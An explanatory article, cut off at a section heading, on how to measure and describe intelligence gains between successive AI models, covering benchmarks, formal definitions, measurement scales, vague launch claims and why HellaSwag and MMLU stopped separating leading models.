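# How to measure and describe the difference in intelligence between successive AI models

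## What does it mean to call one AI model smarter than another?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text, first to predict how a text continues and later to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release a new main model every few months. Each of these main releases is a new model generation relative to the one it replaces. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the generation after GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Readers can't tell from that description what has improved or by how much.

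The usual evidence for such a claim is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) says benchmarks are appealing because anyone can repeat the test, every system faces the same questions, and another run costs little. The score is often the share of tasks that a model gets right on its first attempt. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, has 66 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, runs each task three times, which makes 198 attempts per model. GPT-6 Astra's score of 59.1% corresponds to 117 successes, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 39.9% to 79. Other benchmarks give partial credit, or have judges compare two models' work and turn the wins into a rating, as in chess.

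A score also depends on test conditions, including the harness and the effort setting. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated turns. For a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies a harness that lets the model run code on a machine without internet access and take up to 500 turns per task. The effort setting controls how much computation a model spends on thinking before and while it answers, and it can change the model's score considerably. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 43 points at low effort and 57 at maximum.

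### Four things that "smarter" may mean

In the plainest sense, a new model is smarter than an older one if it learned more facts in training and so correctly answers more questions about law, chemistry or football.

Better reasoning is a separate kind of difference. A workable, testable definition of reasoning is reaching correct conclusions through steps the model has not memorised. A researcher can test for this by changing a problem's names, numbers or premises so that a remembered solution no longer fits, then checking whether the model still gets it right. A correct answer to the original problem is not enough evidence, because the model's training data may have included the question or a close copy of it, which is known as contamination.

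A single score can combine knowledge and reasoning, as it does on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68% on it and GPT-6 Astra scores 64%. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports separate scores for the test's two halves. Both models score 78% on the reasoning questions, while on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%. The four-point lead therefore comes entirely from knowledge. Even the 78% may be inflated, because the test has no private question set and a model may have seen some of the problems before.

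Models also differ in how reliably they complete long tasks. A model may reason well over a page and still fail at a job with a hundred steps, because one bad step can spoil the rest. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to about 61%. A gain too small to notice on single questions can therefore change what a model is good for. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows that run across several applications, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% when Artificial Analysis gave credit for partly finished work, but it finished only 41.6% of the workflows completely and without breaking a rule. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two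 at the top of Epoch's capability scale.

Finally, "smarter" can mean quicker to learn new tasks. Few benchmarks measure this, because most give the model no chance to practise. One exception is a robot simulation that Artificial Analysis previewed in November 2026. Each model practises a task for five episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. The score reflects both what the model learned in practice and what it could already do, and separating the two would require testing the model without practice as well.

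### Two formal definitions

Researchers have tried to replace the everyday word with mathematics. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. An environment is anything in which an agent can act and receive rewards, such as a game or a guessing task, and the total reward in each can never exceed 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

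Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description gets 1/1,024 the weight of one with a 10-bit description.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. In their example, a fourth-degree polynomial fits the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and gives 58 as the next number, but the expected answer on an intelligence test is 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The dispute matters because changing the weights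 can change which of two agents ranks higher.

The definition implies that the smarter of two language models is the one with the higher weighted total, regardless of how it gained its ability. Breadth matters most. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, ranks below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because the simple program has some success in almost every environment and Deep Blue in only one. The definition gives every agent a single score, but nobody can calculate it exactly because no program can compute K in general. The order of two agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program lengths, although Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable systems.

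Chollet thinks that performance is the wrong thing to grade. A developer can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and the skill then reveals little about the system's ability to cope with anything new. Chess again makes the point. No human is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it; a chess program need not have any. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In outline, each task contributes

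(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience),

and an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by their value, gives the system's intelligence. Priors are the relevant information in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty reflects how far the situations in the final test differ from those the system, and its developer, could prepare for.

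For Chollet, two models can be compared fairly only if they can learn the same range of tasks and start with similar prior knowledge, and both must reach the same fixed level of skill. The more intelligent model is the one that needs less experience to reach that level. Chollet does not think that comparing the highest scores they can reach compares their intelligence.

The two definitions can disagree about an ordinary new release. Suppose a developer trains the next generation on ten times as many programming problems, and it becomes better at programming. This improvement counts as greater intelligence under Legg and Hutter's definition, whatever its source, but it may not under Chollet's, which divides by the model's experience, because that has grown too. An outsider who doesn't know what was in the training data can't tell whether the new model is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

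Chollet also built a benchmark based on his definition, a set of grid puzzles that require no learned facts, which has grown into the ARC-AGI series. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence, and reports that the best result on the second version's private set in a 2025 competition was 24%. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, tests how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on it, which means the benchmark is saturated, with the best models scoring too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Efficiency may still separate them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of earlier work on the series, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in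 efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. However, the survey measured efficiency by cost, not by information as Chollet's formula does.

### Rankings, intervals and "twice as smart"

Both definitions concern a latent ability, which nobody can observe directly and researchers infer from results on many tasks. How much they can learn about such an ability from a number depends on the kind of scale the number belongs to.

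A ranking, or ordinal scale, gives only an order. Race placings show that one runner beat another, but not whether the margin was a metre or a lap. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is the standard example, since the step from 15 to 25 degrees is twice the step from 17 to 22. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero of the scale is just the freezing point of water. Saying that one thing is twice another requires a zero that means "none" and a unit to count in.

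Benchmark percentages meet both conditions as counts of solved tasks, but not as measures of ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1%. The newer model succeeds about 1.5 times as often and fails about a third less often, and its odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) are about 2.2 times as high. All three figures are correct, but only the last would support calling the newer model "twice as good". A ten-point gain also need not mean the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale, since the tasks that separate 40% from 50% may be much easier than those that separate 85% from 95%.

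Ratings from paired comparisons have an arbitrary zero too. On AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis sets the scale by giving an older model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, 1,000 points. Giving it 2,000 instead would change the ratios between models' ratings but not the differences. When the company later changed how it fits the ratings, the ratings changed but the order of the models stayed largely the same. "Twice as smart" has no meaning until someone chooses a unit, such as tasks finished per hundred attempts or the length of job a model can complete, and then the claim is about that unit.

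### Nine tests, six leaders

It can be unclear even which of two models is smarter. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis published a new version of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Six models from five companies each led at least one test.

| Test | What the model has to do | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software so that its maintainer would accept the change | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46% |
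| HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 68% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts, and refrain from guessing | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 48 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks on a computer | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 72% |
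| AA-Briefcase | Work on office projects that span several weeks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1812 rating |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do complex technical jobs by typed command | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Run business workflows across applications | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer from long professional documents, meeting every criterion | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 33% |

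Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points on the overall index and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, but the gaps on some individual tests were larger and went in both directions. Claude Opus 5.5 led by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode, while GPT-6 Astra led by 63% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 72% to 61% on the physics problems. A software company and a physics laboratory could therefore both be right to rank the two models in opposite orders. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more extreme case. It led Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored only 46 points overall and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

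For one model to be ahead of another however the tests are weighted, it must do at least as well on every test, and a new generation often does not. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index as it stood in September, but about 45 rating points lower on GDPval-AA v2, a test built from work in 44 occupations. The lower score may be partly because GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap on the index also depended on the choice of tests. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks* reports that the two models performed similarly on the version in use at launch. A revised version put GPT-6 Astra 4 points ahead, and a further revision within days increased the lead to 6.

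Epoch AI fits a single capability scale to many benchmarks, and its data contain a similar reversal. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee scores GPT-6 Astra above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but below it in software engineering (164 to 167).

New releases have since changed the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, tested in the same round, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but 3 points lower on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents.

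## Why do AI companies say little more than "significantly smarter"?

In a talk at Stanford University in spring 2024, before either model existed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said with "a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter" than GPT-4, and GPT-6 "a lot smarter" than GPT-5. He didn't put a number on either prediction. The day before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he told journalists that the model "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025). That December he called GPT-5.2 "the smartest generally-available model in the world", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT model focused on providing 'professional' assistance*. In a September 2026 post, which NDTV reproduced, he called GPT-6 Astra "the best model in the world"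 for science, coding and several other uses. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Launch posts use similar words but put numbers beside them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) calls the model "much smarter across the board" and then lists its scores, including 94.6% on a mathematics competition, 74.9% on a test of repairing real software and 46.2% on hard health questions. These scores are for GPT-5 alone, so readers cannot tell from them how much smarter it is than earlier models. Other parts of the post compare generations. For example, when OpenAI removed the images from questions about pictures, its older model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

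OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra post has fuller tables, with results on about 40 tests, mostly alongside the scores of the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two big launches of November 2026 follow the same pattern of a broad claim supported by specific results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims "improvements in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision". As evidence, it reports that the models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, adds a table of 14 tests with scores for the previous version and three other models. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced "a new standard for professional work". Newsroom America's *OpenAI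 Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists the figures behind this claim. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in many steps, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. It also scored 9 points higher on a test of scientific work.

OpenAI also called the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol "smarter and more efficient" than GPT-6.1 Sol, but the test results reported by Newsroom America compare it with the larger Astra models. Artificial Analysis measured a 2-point gain for GPT-6.2 Sol over GPT-6.1 Sol on its Intelligence Index, compared with a 5-point gain for GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6 Astra.

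AI companies use phrases like "significantly smarter" without scores mostly in talks, briefings and social media, while their launch posts tend to follow such phrases with a list of scores. In neither case do they state how many points, on which tests, make a model "much smarter".

### Possible reasons for the vagueness

The simplest explanation is that the field has no agreed unit for measuring intelligence. The companies' own tables support this, since the gain between two models varies widely from test to test. From Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, scores rose by 4.6 percentage points on a test of office projects, 16.7 on a coding test and 37.3 on a robotics simulation. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the gains ranged from 0.4 points on a life-science test to 92.1 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. An average gain would therefore depend on which tests were included.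 Epoch AI acknowledges in its comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 that "there is no single, objective measure of long-term AI improvements".

The size of a gain also depends on how hard the work is. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic advises most customers to start with Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and office work. Someone who asks both models for a recipe and someone who gives both a week of engineering work can therefore accurately report very different gaps.

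Still, the lack of an agreed unit can't be the whole explanation, because single-number scales exist (a later section examines one, the Epoch Capabilities Index) and OpenAI has published results on one. The GPT-6 Astra post includes a table of Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores at launch, with GPT-6 Astra at 61.2, GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. GPT-6 Astra was therefore 0.3 points ahead of its predecessor and 4.5 points behind a rival, in a post that calls it the world's most intelligent model. The index may have been a poor measure, and its makers soon revised it in a way that widened the gap. But OpenAI had an overall number available and based its description on other results.

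A second possibility is that companies can foresee general improvement but not particular skills. Here the main evidence is historical, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). While a language model trains, its developers track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of one half, the loss on that word is 1 bit; if it gave one quarter, the loss is 2 bits; and so on. The average falls as the developer spends more computation on training, and OpenAI found that it falls along a smooth curve,

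L(C) = aC^b + c.

C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. OpenAI fitted the curve to small models that each used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and used it to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on computer code that was not in the training data.

Skills were harder to predict. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. The forecast was close for most levels of difficulty, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. In another task, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, when its outcome suggested the opposite. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did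 better.

This would explain how Altman could be certain in 2024 that GPT-5 would be smarter yet not say at what, although the link between that remark and OpenAI's loss curves is an inference. It does not explain vague words on launch day, when anyone with access can test the model. Skills are also sometimes predictable. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford extended the past trend to forecast that model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. The forecast was 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Loss also now covers less of what makes a model better. Wildeford notes that developers can also improve a model by training it further on problems with known solutions, letting it think longer before it answers,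 or giving it better tools.

Commercial secrecy is better documented. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training computation or data, citing competition and safety. The only hardware detail in the GPT-5 post is that the model was trained on Microsoft's supercomputers. But a company can keep such details secret and still publish how the model performs. The main problem for readers is that outsiders can't apply a definition like Chollet's, which depends on what the model was trained on.

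It also makes outside evaluators dependent on the company. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR gave no number either, but it did specify a baseline and a kind of task. METR says it based this judgment mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

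Companies may also prefer words nobody can refute. This motive is inferred, but vague words do make a claim harder to disprove. "An expert in any topic" is a risky claim because one expert in one topic can contradict it. Wildeford cites two people who could. The mathematician Daniel Litt did not find GPT-5 noticeably better at mathematical work, and Jesse Richardson, an election forecaster, did not find it good at forecasting elections. Neither finding refutes "much smarter across the board", since it is unclear how many such reports would be enough. GPT-6.2 drew similar complaints. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers saw the models get stuck in unproductive loops, stop before finishing a task and give confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute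 improvements, but conceded that there was room to improve.

Axios reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) but leaves users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra meets the definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and somebody could in principle test whether a model meets that definition.

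Fear of refutation cannot explain the tables, though, because every number in them can be checked. Companies choose which tests to show and where to put them. The opening of the GPT-6 Astra post names three benchmarks on which the model scored between 98% and 100%. The tables further down include a broad exam of expert questions on which it scored 57.2%, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, and several tests that OpenAI built for internal use. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on a test of business workflows, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. Both companies therefore publish some bad results, and they select mainly by giving the good ones more prominence. News reports tend to add to this emphasis. The Next Web (2026), for example, illustrated GPT-6 Astra's progress with the jump on ARC-AGI-3 and three other large gains.

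Companies also choose the conditions under which they test their models. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in its own harness with two changed settings. It says these settings do not target that benchmark, but some of the 92-point gain may come from the harness. On a test of exploiting recent browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. OpenAI attributes the older model's low score to a limit of 300 turns and reports 11.5% for a less restricted run, which would make the new model about 3.4 times as successful. OpenAI disclosed the harness settings and the turn limit only in footnotes.

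### GPT-5: a leap or a small step?

When a company claims a large gain without saying what it is measuring from, others can describe the same gain as small. For example, OpenAI called GPT-5 "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", while Wildeford called it "an incremental step in benchmarks", and both had test results to support their descriptions.

Because GPT-5 was named as the successor to GPT-4, Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and asked whether the step was as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The same benchmarks could hardly measure both steps, because those on which GPT-3 had scored well enough for a useful comparison were saturated before GPT-5 arrived. By then o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and another OpenAI model had reached 99% on a programming test. Epoch therefore used different benchmarks for each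 step, choosing ones that were widely cited at the time and that the older model had struggled with. It found dramatic gains in both steps.

That method makes large gains likely, because a test that the older model fails leaves the most room for the newer one to improve. Epoch acknowledges that the choice is subjective and that the raw percentage points it counted are an imperfect measure. On three benchmarks, however, Epoch had no results for the original GPT-4 and used later, improved versions, which probably makes the gain look smaller than it was.

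Comparing time horizons avoids the problem that tests change between models. On METR's measurements, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller but took less time, 29 months rather than about 33. These increases amount to 5.2 and 4.6 doublings, so the horizon doubled about every six months in both periods.

The critics used a much later baseline. Wildeford compared GPT-5 with the best models on the market that August, some of them only weeks old. GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in Epoch's run of a software test, failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, and was level with Grok and Google's Gemini on a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o3 was less than four months old. If a horizon doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of a little over 1.5 in four months.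 The same steady pace therefore produces a 25-fold gain over GPT-4 but a barely noticeable one over o3.

Wildeford and Epoch agree about the pace. Epoch found both steps consistent with the long-term trend, and Wildeford wrote that GPT-5 was on trend and should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. Wildeford thinks OpenAI might have done better to give the name GPT-5 to o1, its first model to think at length before answering, because o1 was the real break from earlier models. The August 2025 model would then have had the same abilities but a more modest name, and probably a calmer reception.

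For many ordinary users, the baseline was GPT-4o, the older model they had been using, which answered without lengthy thinking. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, most of whom paid nothing, and Goldman reports that GPT-5 was the first OpenAI reasoning model open to free users. OpenAI's own figures also vary with the baseline. The company found that GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error when both could search the web, and about 80% less likely than o3's when GPT-5 was thinking.

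Even if everyone compared GPT-5 with the same older model, they would still disagree about measurement. OpenAI presented GPT-5's 74.9% on the software test as a new state of the art, based on its own run on a fixed subset of 477 tasks, but Epoch's separate run put Claude ahead.

### High-schoolers, lawyers and PhDs

Companies also compare models with people, which seems to provide the unit that scores lack, but even leaders of the same company have made inconsistent comparisons. At the GPT-5 launch, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. A year earlier, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and said PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" was still to come. Their descriptions of GPT-3 differ by more than ten years of age, which suggests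 that neither set of comparisons was based on a measurement.

OpenAI uses the phrase "PhD-level intelligence" in its GPT-5 post in a passage about the model's tone, where it hopes that using the model will feel like "chatting with a helpful friend". The closest thing to evidence in the post is that GPT-5 pro, a version that thinks for longer, scored 88.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Hou, Stickland and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2023, found that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. The model therefore does better than many PhDs on questions like these. But a doctorate certifies that someone has spent years on a problem without a known answer, which no multiple-choice test measures. A less flattering but more informative result in the same post is that GPT-5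 matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases on an internal test of work from more than 40 occupations.

The best-studied comparison of this kind is GPT-4's result on the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the model's score as 298 out of 400, higher than about 90% of test-takers. GPT-3.5 scored 213, higher than about 10%.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) kept GPT-4's score of 298 but compared it with a different group of test-takers. The 90th-percentile figure came from an approximate conversion based on the February sitting in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and as a group they score lower.

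| GPT-4 compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois (basis of the original claim) | about 90th | not given |
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Compared with people who qualified as lawyers, GPT-4 was about average overall and weak at essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay grades, because the graders had not followed the official guidelines. Even the score of 298 is therefore uncertain. As with GPT-5, much of the apparent achievement came from the choice of comparison.

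Even with a better comparison group, an exam score would be a poor guide to a language model's other abilities. An exam tests a small sample of what a lawyer does, and it works because abilities go together in people. Someone who can answer 200 questions on contract and criminal law can nearly always also follow a conversation with a client, notice a missing page or remember last week's meeting, so examiners need not test these things. In a language model, the same answers may come from a different mixture of abilities. In the same report, GPT-4 reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate school entrance exam but was below the 5th in competitive programming, a gap that would be strange in a person.

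IQ tests depend even more on comparison with people. An IQ score ranks a person against others of the same age, but a language model has no age group. Test-makers give the test to a large sample of people, set the average at 100 for each age group and scale the results so that about 98% of people score below 130. When Galatzer-Levy, Munday, McGiffin and colleagues (2024) tried parts of a standard adult intelligence test on several models, most scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and even higher on working memory, which in people is tested by having them hold strings of letters and numbers in mind. On reasoning about pictures, the models that could see images scored between the 0.1st and the 10th percentile. An average of such different scores would not describe any of these abilities. The memory result is also less impressive than it sounds, because the string stays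 in the model's input while it answers, whereas a person has to remember it.

A model can also score higher on a test if its training data included the questions. Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI gives models IQ tests, and in April 2025 it listed OpenAI's o3 at 136 on a test that anyone can find online and at 116 on one that Lott kept offline. A score of 136 is higher than about 99% of people's scores, and 116 is higher than about 86%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but contamination is an obvious possible explanation for the gap.

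Comparisons with humans can be useful even if a model doesn't resemble a person. Exam boards write their questions without any AI company in mind, thousands of candidates have already established how difficult the exams are, and most readers have some idea of what it takes to pass. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. It also checked for questions that had appeared in the training data, scored each exam with and without them, and reported the lower result. Martínez's corrections don't change the difference between generations. On the reported scores, GPT-3.5 failed the bar exam and GPT-4 passed it comfortably, regardless of which other candidates they are compared with.

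A comparison between models and people is better supported when both do the same task and the claim covers only that task. ARC-AGI-3 allows this because its makers recorded how many actions people needed to complete each level. In the GPT-6 Astra post, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the model was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels and concludes that it had effectively reached human level on this benchmark. Unlike "PhD-level expert in any topic", this claim specifies the task, the measure and the human baseline, and another tester could disprove it if it were wrong.

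## What do MMLU and HellaSwag test, and why do they no longer separate models?

For several years, developers often reported a new language model's scores on two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and MMLU, to show that it was smarter than the last. Neither is among the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' October 2026 index. The best models now score so close together on both that a new generation has almost no room to show a gain. Even when scores had more room to rise, a gain was weak evidence of better reasoning.

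### HellaSwag: choosing what comes next

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, set out to test common sense about everyday events. The model reads the start of a passage and picks the likeliest of four continuations. An item might look like this:

A man leans a ladder against his house and climbs up with a bucket. He

- (A) scoops wet leaves out of the gutter and drops them into the bucket.
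- (B) climbs into the bucket and rinses the ladder with the roof.
- (C) folds the gutter in half and waits for it to dry in the bucket of the gutter.
- (D) jumps onto the leaves and paddles them to the other end of the house.

The passages come from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow, and the right answer is the text that came next. Zellers and colleagues used OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, to write a large supply of wrong endings. They then trained BERT, a Google model from the same year, on one part of the data to tell human endings from machine-written ones. In the other part, they replaced the wrong endings that BERT spotted easily with new ones. They split the data again and repeated the process until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. Finally, crowd workers rated the endings, and the researchers replaced any machine-written ones that people found realistic. This left 70,000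 items.

A majority vote of five human workers was correct on 95.6% of the test items. The best model, the larger version of BERT, scored 47.3%, and guessing gives 25%.

Zellers and colleagues chose this laborious method because their previous test, SWAG, had failed within months. BERT scored 86.7% on it, and people scored about 88%. But when the researchers showed BERT only the four endings, without the passage, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%. BERT had largely learned to recognise machine-written prose, which takes no common sense. The new filter was meant to remove such clues, but it could remove only those that BERT could detect.

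### MMLU: an exam in 57 subjects

MMLU is closer to a school exam. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, thought that tests like HellaSwag covered abilities "that almost every child has", and wanted one on subjects that people have to study. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing and graduate school exams. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Two items might be:

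- Which organ makes insulin? (A) liver (B) pancreas (C) kidney (D) spleen
- A shop cuts a price by 20%, then raises the reduced price by 10%. What share of the original price does it now charge? (A) 88% (B) 90% (C) 92% (D) 110%

The prompt usually contains five questions from the same subject with their answers, followed by the new question. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters it assigns the highest probability of coming next.

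Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam candidates where they had that figure and educated guesses elsewhere. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and its three smaller versions did no better than chance. A smaller model trained specifically to answer questions scored 48.9%.

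GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could recite the rules for the order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

### The scores at which they stopped being useful

Both tests lost most of their value for comparing leading models in 2023. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, 0.3 points below the human score, and 86.4% on MMLU. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly all of the following year's leading models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, scored between 86% and 87% on MMLU. GPT-4o scored 87.4%, about a point more than its predecessor, although it gained more than ten points on a test of competition mathematics.

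MMLU scores also depended on how the tester worded the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried 24 wordings and found that a model's score varied by 4 to 5 points, so a change in wording could reverse the ranking of two leading models that were one point apart. Later models still improved, and OpenAI's o3 reached 93%, but that took two years, during which models changed enormously by most other measures.

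Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to separate models again. They ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added harder science problems and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which cuts the success rate of guessing from 25% to a little over 10%. On the new test, GPT-4o scored 72.6% and GPT-4 Turbo 63.7%, a gap of nine points compared with one point on MMLU. The gap widened because MMLU had too few questions that one model could answer and the other couldn't, not because their abilities changed.

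### Why neither test isolates reasoning

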